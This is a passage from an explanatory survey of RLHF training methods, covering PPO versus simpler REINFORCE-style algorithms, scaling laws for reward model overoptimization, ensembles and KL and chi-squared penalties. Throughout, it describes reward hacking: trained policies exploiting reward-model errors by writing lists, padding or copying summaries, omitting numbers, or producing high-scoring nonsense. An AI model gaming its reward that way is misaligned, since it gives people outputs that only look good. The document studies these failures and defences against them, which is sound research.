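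The prompts could make a large difference in special cases. Training with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the training set of a grade-school math benchmark raised the policy's score on that benchmark from 46% to 62%. But a recipe that works on one model can fail on another after a change that looks harmless. When Ivison and colleagues gave the Llama 3 model a mix with more math and coding prompts, its average fell from 65.8 to 58.9, and its reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6.

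### The case that much of PPO is unnecessary

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that PPO solves problems that language models mostly don't have. A robot's rewards are noisy because the same action can have different results, whereas adding a token to a given passage always produces the same longer passage. The reward model also scores only the finished answer. The policy already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, which makes wild updates less likely.

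If the argument is right, training can treat the whole answer as one action. Ahmadian and colleagues returned to REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, which follows the gradient

average of (R − b) × ∇ log π(answer)

Here R is the answer's reward after the KL penalty, and b is a baseline, such as the average of past rewards. Training makes answers whose reward exceeds the baseline more likely and the rest less likely, without needing a value network.

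Sampling several answers to the same prompt gives a better baseline. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. If four answers receive rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the last has a baseline of 2 and a weight of +4, while the first has a baseline of 3.7 and a weight of −2.7. ReMax, which Ziniu Li and colleagues proposed in 2023, also drops the value network. Its baseline is the reward of one extra answer, generated by choosing the most likely token at every step.

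Ahmadian and colleagues tested each part of the argument separately. They first varied λ, the weight on the final reward in PPO's advantage estimates. Reward was highest when λ was 1 and dropped steadily as λ was lowered. They then found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average and that removing it did no harm. The Hugging Face reproduction also had low clipping rates.

They then compared whole methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows how often each method's answers beat the reference answers in the TL;DR summarization and HH conversation datasets, for policies built on the open models Pythia and Llama.

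| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| PPO with λ at 1 and no clipping or ratio | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

The second row still uses a learned baseline, so comparing it with REINFORCE gives some idea of what that extra network contributes. Dropping the network and treating each answer as a single action raised the win rate by 0.3 to 3 points. The earlier step, in which training stopped relying on predictions from partial answers, raised it by up to 20 points. RLOO improved the win rate further, but it generates four answers for every prompt.

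### PPO's defense

The PPO model in this comparison may have been poor. On the HH data, its answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO. An answer of about a dozen words will often lose to a fuller one, and a judge that favors length would widen the gap.

Xu and colleagues had much better results from PPO on similar data. Their tuned PPO model won 57% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred answers and lost 22%, while their DPO model won 55%. DPO's win rate is fairly close to the 61.9% that Ahmadian and colleagues reported, but PPO's is far above their 32%. The comparison is rough because the studies used different Llama models and may have counted ties differently, but it suggests that a large part of PPO's deficit came from how it was tuned. Defenders of REINFORCE can reply that it did well without such tuning, and that an algorithm that only experts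 can run is at a disadvantage.

The argument from deterministic text is also incomplete. The environment adds no randomness, but the policy still picks every later token at random. In a long answer, a good sentence can earn a low reward because of a mistake hundreds of tokens later. A good value network could distinguish the sentence from the mistake, while REINFORCE gives every token the same weight. The HH answers in this study averaged about 100 tokens at most, so they hardly test this advantage. Ahmadian and colleagues also left out tasks that reward intermediate steps.

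Clipping rarely takes effect when the policy changes slowly between batches. A developer may still need it when taking many passes over each batch or generating answers with an outdated copy of the policy, because both tend to produce larger probability ratios.

### Newer ablations with checkable answers

By 2025, much of this research had moved to math and programming, where software can check an answer and no model of human preferences is needed. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) tested popular techniques for training models to reason. How well most of them worked depended heavily on the model type, data, reward and other settings, which helps explain why researchers recommend opposite solutions to the same problem. For example, leaving out answers that exceed the length limit improved accuracy on short and medium-length reasoning tasks but helped little on the longest ones.

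One disagreement is over whether GRPO should divide by the standard deviation. GRPO takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average reward of several answers to the same prompt, and then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. Dividing gives correct answers more weight when they are rare. If one of eight answers is correct, it gets an advantage of 2.6, but if four are correct, each gets 1.

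With a reward model, the same division by the standard deviation can amplify noise. Four answers with scores of 1.00, 1.02, 1.04 and 1.06 get the same advantages as four with scores of 0, 2, 4 and 6, although the first set may differ only by the reward model's error. A program that marks answers right or wrong gives four equally good answers the same score, so they produce no update. An ablation on math problems scored this way therefore can't measure how much this amplification would harm RLHF.

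Findings about the KL penalty transfer even less well. In the math experiments by Shah and colleagues, a stronger penalty lowered scores throughout, which supports training with a weak penalty or none. A sound answer checker gives gibberish no points however far the policy has moved, but Ziegler and colleagues found that a learned reward model can reward it. So a reasoning model's success without a KL penalty is weak evidence that a model trained on human preferences can also do without one.

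### Repairs and detours

Two groups made PPO training more stable while keeping the algorithm's parts. Zheng and colleagues trained the value network before the policy, and Xu and colleagues normalized advantages and enlarged the batch. These repairs count as reducing the instability rather than removing it, because each group tested them in its own setup and the Llama 3 training run by Ivison and colleagues still went wrong after a change of prompts.

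REINFORCE, RLOO, GRPO and DPO have no value network whose errors could disrupt training. But DPO is unstable in a different way, as its collapse on CodeContest showed.

Pattern collapse is a separate problem because it comes from the reward model. REINFORCE and RLOO optimize the same learned score as PPO, so a policy can still learn to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly. Ahmadian and colleagues did not study this risk. Their simpler algorithms reached higher rewards, but higher rewards indicate better answers only while the reward model remains accurate.

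## Experiments on optimizing a reward model too far, and on ensembles

If a policy trains long enough against a fixed reward model, its real quality starts to fall while its score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimization. Finding where it begins requires a second measure of quality, because the score alone doesn't show it.

### Human judges and split data

Stiennon and colleagues used human judgments as the second measure. They trained a series of summarization policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL coefficient so that some policies moved much further from the reference model than others. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more, labelers liked them less, although the reward model predicted the opposite. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated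 with the labelers' preferences. One over-optimized policy had a KL divergence of 250 nats from its reference model, compared with 14 for the group's largest final policy.

The same thing happens with scores that aren't learned from human choices. ROUGE, a standard measure in summarization research, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. When Stiennon and colleagues used ROUGE to pick the best of N summaries, quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than with any of their reward models. ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It matched about 57% of labelers' choices on the supervised model's summaries, but only about 50%, no better than chance, on summaries from policies trained with human feedback, where the reward models still matched 62%.

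Every point on such a curve requires many human judgments, so Bai and colleagues tried a test that needed fewer. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained the policy against one model and scored it with the other, much as a held-out test set is used to detect overfitting. Both models' scores rose, but a gap opened between them as they did.

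Bai and colleagues cautioned that the two reward models might share the same flaws. If both overrated answers written as lists, for example, a switch to lists would count as a real improvement in the test. The gap between the two models' scores is therefore better read as a lower limit on how much the policy exploited the reward model it was trained on.

### A gold reward model in place of people

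In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labelers with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They called it the gold reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher score as preferred. They then trained "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels.

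The policies were optimized only against the proxy's score, and the researchers used the gold model to measure how good the answers really were. Most policies had 1.2 billion parameters. Gold scores cost little, so the researchers could trace complete curves for dozens of combinations of model and data, which would have been too expensive with human judges.

One riddle in the experiments was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100 samples, the top answer was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. Its proxy score was almost four times as high, but its gold score was −0.34. The proxy had only 12 million parameters. Scores on single questions follow no clean trend, and the curves are smooth only because they average over many questions.

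### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues expressed the gain in gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They used the square root because KL behaves like a squared distance. The best fits were

best-of-N: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The paper writes the constants a and b as α and β, but this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient β. The constants take different values in the two formulas. In both, a determines how fast quality rises at first, and b determines how strongly overoptimization lowers it.

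Some invented constants show how to find a peak. Suppose that a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-N. The slope of the curve is a − 2bd, which reaches 0 at

d = a/(2b) = 2.5

The gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples per prompt. The gain there is a²/(4b) = 1.25 standard deviations of the gold score. Sampling more answers makes the chosen ones worse, and at 25 nats the whole gain would be gone.

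For reinforcement learning, suppose that a = 1 and b = 0.4, again invented. The slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at

d = e^(a/b − 1) = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5

The peak is at about 20 nats, where the gain is b·d ≈ 1.8. If a better reward model lowers b from 0.4 to 0.35, the peak moves to about 41 nats and the gain rises to 2.2. Because b appears in an exponent, a small improvement in the reward model can double how far, in nats, the policy can safely move.

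Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning has weaker support. It implies an infinitely steep rise at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small distances, but the group kept it because the alternatives fitted or extrapolated worse.

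Gao and colleagues linked the constants to two ways a proxy can mislead. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus random noise, and that the noise varies as much as the quality does. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then only 1 point better than average, because half of its apparent advantage is noise. Such noise makes quality rise more slowly than the proxy's score, but it can't make quality fall. The group attributed the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, for which its scores no longer reflect quality. This interpretation fits the curves, but no experiment separated the two causes.

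KL divergence is a fair way to compare two PPO runs in the same setup, but not to compare a PPO run with best-of-N. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, and also began to overoptimize at a larger divergence. Best-of-N changes the policy only by selecting on reward, while reinforcement learning also changes it in ways that don't affect the reward. When the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

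### Larger reward models and more comparisons

With the data held constant, larger reward models had smaller values of *b* for both methods. For reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fit reward models of every size, so the entire benefit of size came from weaker overoptimization. The trend was smooth enough to predict the peak gold score from the reward model's size.

The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. But their gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The group had expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model faster. They tested only two sizes, so they could have missed a trend.

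More comparisons raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, though the coefficients a and b didn't change in a regular way. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance, which corresponds to a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Training for four passes through 2,000 comparisons instead of one lowered the loss only from 0.686 to 0.684 and left the gold score unchanged, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons brought the loss to 0.655.

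Stiennon and colleagues had measured similar effects with human labels, but only on accuracy. Doubling the number of comparisons raised their reward models' accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling model size raised it by about 1.8.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for the rule for data that Gao and colleagues had not found. They first proved an upper limit on the gain in true quality:

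gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of quality among answers, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms limits the gain. With an invented p of 0.001 and 300,000 comparisons, the second term is 6.4, so moving the policy further than 6.4 nats can't raise the highest possible gain. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the second term to 8.7 nats, but the highest possible gain by only 17%.

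The experiment used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The number of comparisons used to train the proxies, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score that best-of-N reached with each proxy grew roughly with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. Randomizing the labels so that a third of them differed from the gold model's choice made the fit less close, but the trend remained.

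The evidence for strongly diminishing returns is good, but the exact formula is less certain. Each fit used ten reward models, and plain log M fit almost as well for the smallest proxy (99.0%). Aouad and colleagues added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 per prompt, so they did not test the effect of collecting more comparisons on the same prompts. They also did not train a policy, but selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, using up to 8,192 per prompt, or about 8 nats. Baldo and colleagues trained a story-writing policy, and it still got worse after reaching a peak.

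### What the KL penalty changed

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. In a separate test, they tried penalties of several sizes on a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, with a reward model of the same size. The gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, so adding a penalty did not improve the score at any given divergence. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, which has the same effect as early stopping (ending training before quality declines).

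The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so the gap between apparent and real quality widened.

Early stopping is still valuable. Developers who train on human labels have no gold score for deciding when to stop, and a penalty that holds the policy near the peak preserves the gains. Zheng and colleagues found that a KL penalty gave their runs lasting stability, as expected if the penalty acts like early stopping. But if Gao and colleagues are right, only a better reward model can raise the peak itself.

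They were cautious about this result because they had seen some evidence that it depended heavily on the training settings, and they had mostly used PPO's defaults. PPO also limits each update, which slows the policy's drift even when the explicit penalty is zero. They could not explain why this indirect limit seemed to lead to less overoptimization than the explicit penalty.

The fitted curve also gives a rough estimate of what fresh labels could achieve. Suppose developers split a distance d into k rounds and train a new reward model before each. If a and b stay the same in every round and the distances add up, the total gain is

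R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

With the invented constants used earlier (a = 1, b = 0.4, d = 4.5), one round gives a gain of 1.8 and four rounds give 4.3. Fresh labels would not recover the progress lost to random noise, because that loss is part of a. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it must fail for a large number of rounds k, since the curve is wrong at very small distances. The prediction does agree in direction with Anthropic's results from weekly retraining.

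### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it might seem to avoid the problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two relatives on the Reddit summarization data. All three methods start from the same quantity, x, which measures how much further training has raised the preferred answer's probability than the rejected one's. They differ in the loss:

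- DPO: −log σ(x), which always falls a little more as x grows
- IPO: (x − 1)², which rises again once x passes 1
- SLiC: max(0, 1 − x), which is flat once x passes 1

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' outputs with the human-written summaries. With all three methods, the win rate followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling as the KL divergence grew. Policies with a weak constraint often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse.

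IPO overoptimized least, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with it showed little or no overoptimization. The smallest model moved furthest from its reference model and deteriorated almost immediately. DPO and SLiC performed similarly, even though SLiC's loss stops decreasing once the gap between preferred and rejected responses reaches 1.

The reinforcement-learning curve from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data don't clearly favor their curve over that quadratic.

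The training statistics gave no reliable warning of the decline. For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the model's accuracy at predicting preferences were only weakly related to the quality of the summaries. A fall in the probability of the preferred answers, which worried Meta's engineers enough that they added a term to counter it, wasn't a reliable warning either. Summaries improved at first as that probability fell, and only later got worse.

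Rafailov and colleagues attributed the problem to the loss covering only answers in the comparison data, a limitation that Xu and colleagues also identified. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data.

DPO therefore still overoptimizes, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. There is less human evidence for this than for PPO, because GPT-4 judged every summary. The largest model tested was also small compared with deployed systems.

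### Several reward models instead of one

If a policy scores well by exploiting one reward model's mistakes, a second reward model with different mistakes might expose it. As early as 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on its own random sample of the comparisons. They drew the samples with replacement (bootstrapping), so each model missed roughly a third of the comparisons. The agent trained on the average of the three normalized scores.

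They also used the ensemble to choose which pairs people would compare. From a large pool of candidates, they selected the pairs on which the three models' predictions differed most, hoping the labels for these would be the most informative. They described this method as a crude approximation to choosing the most useful questions. In some tasks, the agent did worse with it than with randomly chosen pairs.

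Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used disagreement as a defense instead. They compared three ways to combine the scores r₁ to r_k from k reward models:

- mean: the average of the scores
- worst case: the lowest score
- variance-penalized: the average minus λ times the variance of the scores

An example with invented scores from three reward models shows how these rules differ. The last column uses λ = 0.5.

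| Answer | Scores | True quality | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a sound answer | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.10 |
| B, exploits one model | 4.0, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | −0.06 |
| C, exploits all three | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

If only A and B are available, the mean selects B because of one inflated score, while the worst-case and variance-penalized rules select A. If C is also available, every rule selects it. The three models give C nearly the same score, so their scores don't distinguish it from an excellent answer.

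Caution has a price as well. Under the worst-case rule, a single reward model that underrates a good answer is enough to reject it.

### How well ensembles worked with simulated labels

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using open models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences served as the gold standard. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same data but with different random starting values in the last layer and a different order of examples. In half of the setups, they also flipped 25% of the labels, because human labelers disagree at about that rate.

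For best-of-N with 44-million-parameter reward models, all three rules improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with flipped labels (the paper's abstract gives 70%). The worst-case and variance-penalized rules showed no overoptimization up to 12,500 samples per prompt, or 8.4 nats, but the mean overoptimized with flipped labels.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, they prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the resulting policy had a much lower gold score. The early-stopping account explains this trade-off, because a penalty strong enough to keep a policy from exploiting a poor reward model's errors also stops it before it has improved much.

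The ensembles still helped with larger reward models and with more data. They also take less compute to train than a larger reward model, because each member needs only fine-tuning, not a new pretraining run. But the flipped labels were random. If people consistently misjudge a certain kind of answer, every member learns the same misjudgment, as with answer C.

### Members that share their mistakes

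Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much the members of an ensemble differ. They pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. For each task, they then fine-tuned every copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per size. Two of the three tasks used human comparisons, one from Reddit summaries and the other from Anthropic's data on helpful replies. The third rewarded factual consistency in news summaries.

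The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. On Reddit summaries, the largest averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more on the answers that optimization selects. When two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Reward models that shared their pretraining tended to overrate the same answers, even at the largest size.

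The Bradley–Terry model leaves the zero point of rewards arbitrary, which causes a problem when scores from different reward models are combined. If one reward model happens to score every answer to a prompt 5 points higher than the others do, its score will almost never be the lowest, so it has almost no effect under the worst-case rule. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each comparison toward 0.

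They then compared ensembles of five models with different pretraining to ensembles of five that differed only in fine-tuning. For best-of-N on Reddit summaries, judged by a larger reward model, the outputs beat the supervised model's

- 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, on average
- 87.3% with an ensemble that shared its pretraining
- 90.0% with an ensemble that did not

Both ensembles used the mean. Differences between the rules were generally small, but the worst-case rule did poorly overall, unlike in Coste and colleagues' experiments with flipped labels.

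With reinforcement learning, policies moved much further and overoptimization became visible. It was most common with single reward models and least common with ensembles of separately pretrained models, but even these didn't always prevent it. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human comparisons instead of simulated ones and trained each policy roughly to convergence, drew a more negative conclusion about ensembles than Coste and colleagues. Either difference could explain this.

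Inspecting the outputs revealed failures that no member of the ensemble had detected. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but after training against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. The Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much from the post. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

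Eisenstein and colleagues explained this by where the ensemble members disagree. The members' scores vary on borderline cases similar to those in the training data. Far from that data, all the members may extend the same wrong pattern, so low disagreement there is weak evidence of accuracy. These results also weaken the split-data test by Bai and colleagues. Its two reward models came from the same pretraining, so the test probably understated how much the policy exploited the reward model.

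By the standard used for the other failures, ensembles reduce overoptimization but do not fix it. They delay and weaken it without removing the errors that all members share. Pretraining each member separately removes some of these errors, but few developers would accept the cost for a reward model.

### Averaging the weights

Running five reward models during training also takes more memory and time, so researchers have looked for ensembles that need less of both. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several. In one, the members share a single network but have separate output layers. In another, each member has its own small set of added weights, known as LoRA. In a comparison that *UMM-RM* cites, the LoRA approach was more effective against exploitation than separate output layers.

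WARM (2024), short for weight averaged reward models, goes further and keeps only one network. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues fine-tuned several reward models under different conditions and averaged their parameters. A weight of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 in three models becomes 0.4 in the merged one. The merged model needs no more compute to run than a single reward model, and *UMM-RM* credits the method with more reliable scores on unfamiliar outputs.

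Averaging two networks weight by weight generally produces nonsense if their pretraining differed, because they store similar information in different places. Eisenstein and colleagues noted that WARM covers only models that share their pretraining, which is the less diverse kind of ensemble in their experiments. A merged model also outputs a single score, so developers can no longer take the lowest score or penalize disagreement. Weight averaging may smooth out quirks that individual models pick up in fine-tuning, but it has no obvious way to correct an error they all share.

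### What a simulated labeler leaves out

These experiments are affordable because they define quality as the score given by a gold reward model. For the riddle about holes and water, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 30,000 samples described a pothole. The gold model scored it at 0.55, higher than "A sponge", so it counts as an improvement under the experiment's definition of quality.

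The main limitation Gao and colleagues named is that their curves measure the gap between a reward model and its labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people actually want. A labeler may choose an answer that only appears to do the job, as happened with the robot hand that seemed to grasp an object. A policy can exploit that weakness even if the reward model reproduces the labels perfectly, and the gold score would not fall.

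The gold model may also be too similar to the proxies. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, both were GPT-3 models, so they could share errors that would not show up in the measurements. Eisenstein and colleagues found signs of this with their evaluator, a larger T5 model fine-tuned on the same comparisons as the reward models it was checking. They detected more overoptimization when they instead used PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. Aouad and colleagues reduced the risk by using a gold model based on Llama and proxies based on Qwen, two separately developed model families, but they also had no human judges.

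Simulated labels are also cleaner than human ones. Gao and colleagues' gold model gave consistent labels, and the errors in Coste and colleagues' labels occurred regardless of how hard the comparison was. Human labelers err more often on some kinds of answers than on others, and a policy will drift during training toward the answers they overrate.

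## What theory says a KL penalty and a single reward can achieve

A KL penalty limits that drift, but developers can't tell from β alone by how much. Theory gives an exact answer for an ideal case, in which training continues until no change to the policy would raise its average penalized reward.

### Where training would end

For a prompt x, the best policy gives an answer y the probability

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

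where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Solving the formula for the reward gives r = β log(π*/ρ) + β log Z. For any policy π, the training objective then becomes

average of [r − β log(π/ρ)] = β log Z − β · KL(π, π*)

KL(π, π*) is the policy's divergence from the best policy. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) distinguishes it from the penalty, which is the divergence from the reference model. KL(π, π*) is never negative and equals 0 only when π and π* are identical. Since β log Z doesn't depend on π, no other policy can do as well as π*.

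*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as an update of beliefs, with the reference model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. DPO's loss follows from the same formula, because subtracting the rewards of two answers to the same prompt cancels Z.

Under the optimal policy, an extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds relative to any other answer by e^(1/β). At the β of 0.05 used by Stiennon and colleagues, that is a factor of 485 million. If the reference model's answers had normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1, the optimal policy would be 1/(2β²) = 200 nats from the reference model. Their largest policy ended at 14 nats, so it probably stopped far short of the optimum. The final policy therefore depends on when training stops as well as on β.

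### A large exploit at a modest KL divergence

Suppose the reference model gives one bad answer with a probability of 0.0001. The reward model overrates this answer by 10 points and correctly scores all the others 0. The formula gives these results:

| β | Probability of the bad answer | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5% | 0.06 nats |
| 1 | 69% | 5.7 nats |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 9.2 nats |

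Halving β from 2 to 1 makes a rare mistake the usual answer. Even a policy that always gives the bad answer is only 9.2 nats from the reference model, while Stiennon and colleagues' successful summarizer was 14 nats from its own, so a modest KL divergence doesn't rule out a large exploit.

A bad answer reaches a probability of 50% when its excess reward is about β × log(1/ρ), where β is the KL coefficient and ρ is the answer's probability under the reference model. For a long string of gibberish, log(1/ρ) can be in the hundreds, which is why the penalty worked against the nonsense in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment. The penalty offers much less protection against patterns that are already common in the reference model's answers. Suppose 8% of those answers are lists, as in the helpfulness data that Eisenstein and colleagues used, and lists receive 0.12 extra reward. Under the Bradley–Terry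 model, that difference means labelers would choose a list over an otherwise equally good answer only 53% of the time. Yet at a β of 0.05, the best policy would write lists about half of the time, with a KL divergence of only 0.6 nats from the reference model.

These figures apply to a policy that reaches the optimum, which real training seldom does. For shorter runs, the formula shows which way the objective moves the policy but not how far.

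### Reward errors with heavy tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked what happens when the reward has enormous errors on a few answers. They wrote the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true quality and X is the error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Power laws have heavy tails, while the normal distribution has light ones.

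If the reward has a heavy tail under the reference model, some policy earns an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The proof constructs one:

1. Choose a high threshold t and raise the chance of scoring above it to c/t.
2. These answers add about c points or more to the average, because each scores at least t.
3. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × log(1/P), where P is the reference model's chance of scoring above t.
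4. With a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks toward 0 as t rises.

The table shows the KL divergence needed to gain about 10 points in this way when P is 1/t³, a heavy tail, and when P is e^(−t), a light one.

| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
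| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

If true quality has a light tail, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference model is almost equally good. The policy can therefore earn a huge reward with almost no gain in quality. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The result applies to language models because adding the same token to the same text always produces the same new text, and the reward depends only on the finished text.

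A light-tailed error gives a better outcome if it is also independent of quality. The factor exp(U/β) in the optimal policy then splits into exp(V/β) × exp(X/β), so the policy favors good answers just as strongly as if the reward had no error. Kwa and colleagues proved that in this case true quality grows without limit as β approaches 0, provided quality has no upper limit.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent of quality. In one counterexample, quality follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The error has a variance of 4 for mediocre answers (those within one standard deviation of the average) and is always 0 for the rest. The error averages 0 at every level of quality, so the reward is unbiased. But the highest scores belong mostly to mediocre answers with large errors, so selecting ever higher scores eventually returns average quality to its starting level.

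The group looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for random tokens were roughly normally distributed, as were the larger model's scores for text written by a Llama chat model. It was unclear whether the larger model's scores for random tokens were heavy-tailed. The group also searched for token sequences that the larger model overrated. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence it found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points of reward, at a KL divergence of 13 nats.

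The theorem shows that a catastrophically harmful policy with low KL divergence exists, but not that PPO would find it. Kwa and colleagues thought it more likely that reward and KL divergence would rise together. Strictly, a model that reads texts of limited length can't have a heavy-tailed reward, because it has only finitely many possible inputs. The theorem also doesn't explain the measured overoptimization, unless the reward models in those experiments had heavier tails than the two Kwa and colleagues tested. They suspected that the overoptimization came from dependence between error and quality.

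Developers can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward. But if large differences in reward are real, as with profits from trading stocks, a policy trained with a cap learns to ignore them.

### Chi-squared penalties

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) proposed a chi-squared penalty, which rises faster than the KL penalty. The KL penalty grows with the average of log(π/ρ), and the chi-squared penalty grows with the average of π/ρ. Making an answer a thousand times as likely as it is under ρ raises log(π/ρ) for that answer from 0 to 6.9, and π/ρ from 1 to 1,000.

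If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under a KL penalty can make an answer up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as the reference model does. Adding the chi-squared penalty lowers this limit to roughly 1 + R/β. In the earlier example with β at 1, this reduces the bad answer's probability from 69% to about 0.09%. But the added penalty would equally restrict a rare, excellent answer that deserved its 10 points.

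The method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. It replaces log(π/ρ) in the loss with π/ρ + log(π/ρ) and limits extreme values. Its guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy and bounds how much worse the trained one can be, up to constant factors:

shortfall ≤ V × e^(2R) × √(C × log(M/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of comparisons, M is the number of policies the model could represent, δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and V limits the range of rewards those policies imply. C measures how well the data cover the comparison policy. It is 1 for the reference model and 100 for a policy that always gives an answer the reference model gives 1% of the time. DPO's guarantee depends instead on the worst-covered policy the model could learn.

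A small example from the paper shows the difference between DPO and χPO. The reference model gives an answer worth 0.5 half the time. Two rare answers, worth 1 and 0, each have a probability of 0.5%, and everything else is worth 0. In about 13% of datasets with 100 comparisons, neither rare answer appears, so the data doesn't show which one is good. If the model rates the wrong one higher and β is 0.1, DPO's formula gives the worthless answer a probability of 60%, and the policy's average quality falls from 0.26 to 0.20. With χPO, the worthless answer gets 3% and average quality rises to 0.47. DPO does better with a larger β, but its average never gets above about 0.42.

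In practice, the guarantee is weak. It assumes that labelers follow a single Bradley–Terry reward, that the model can represent the best policy, and that the developer knows how to set β. With rewards ranging over 10 points, the factor e^(2R) is about 485 million, so the bound shows how the need for data grows but is far too loose to predict a policy's score.

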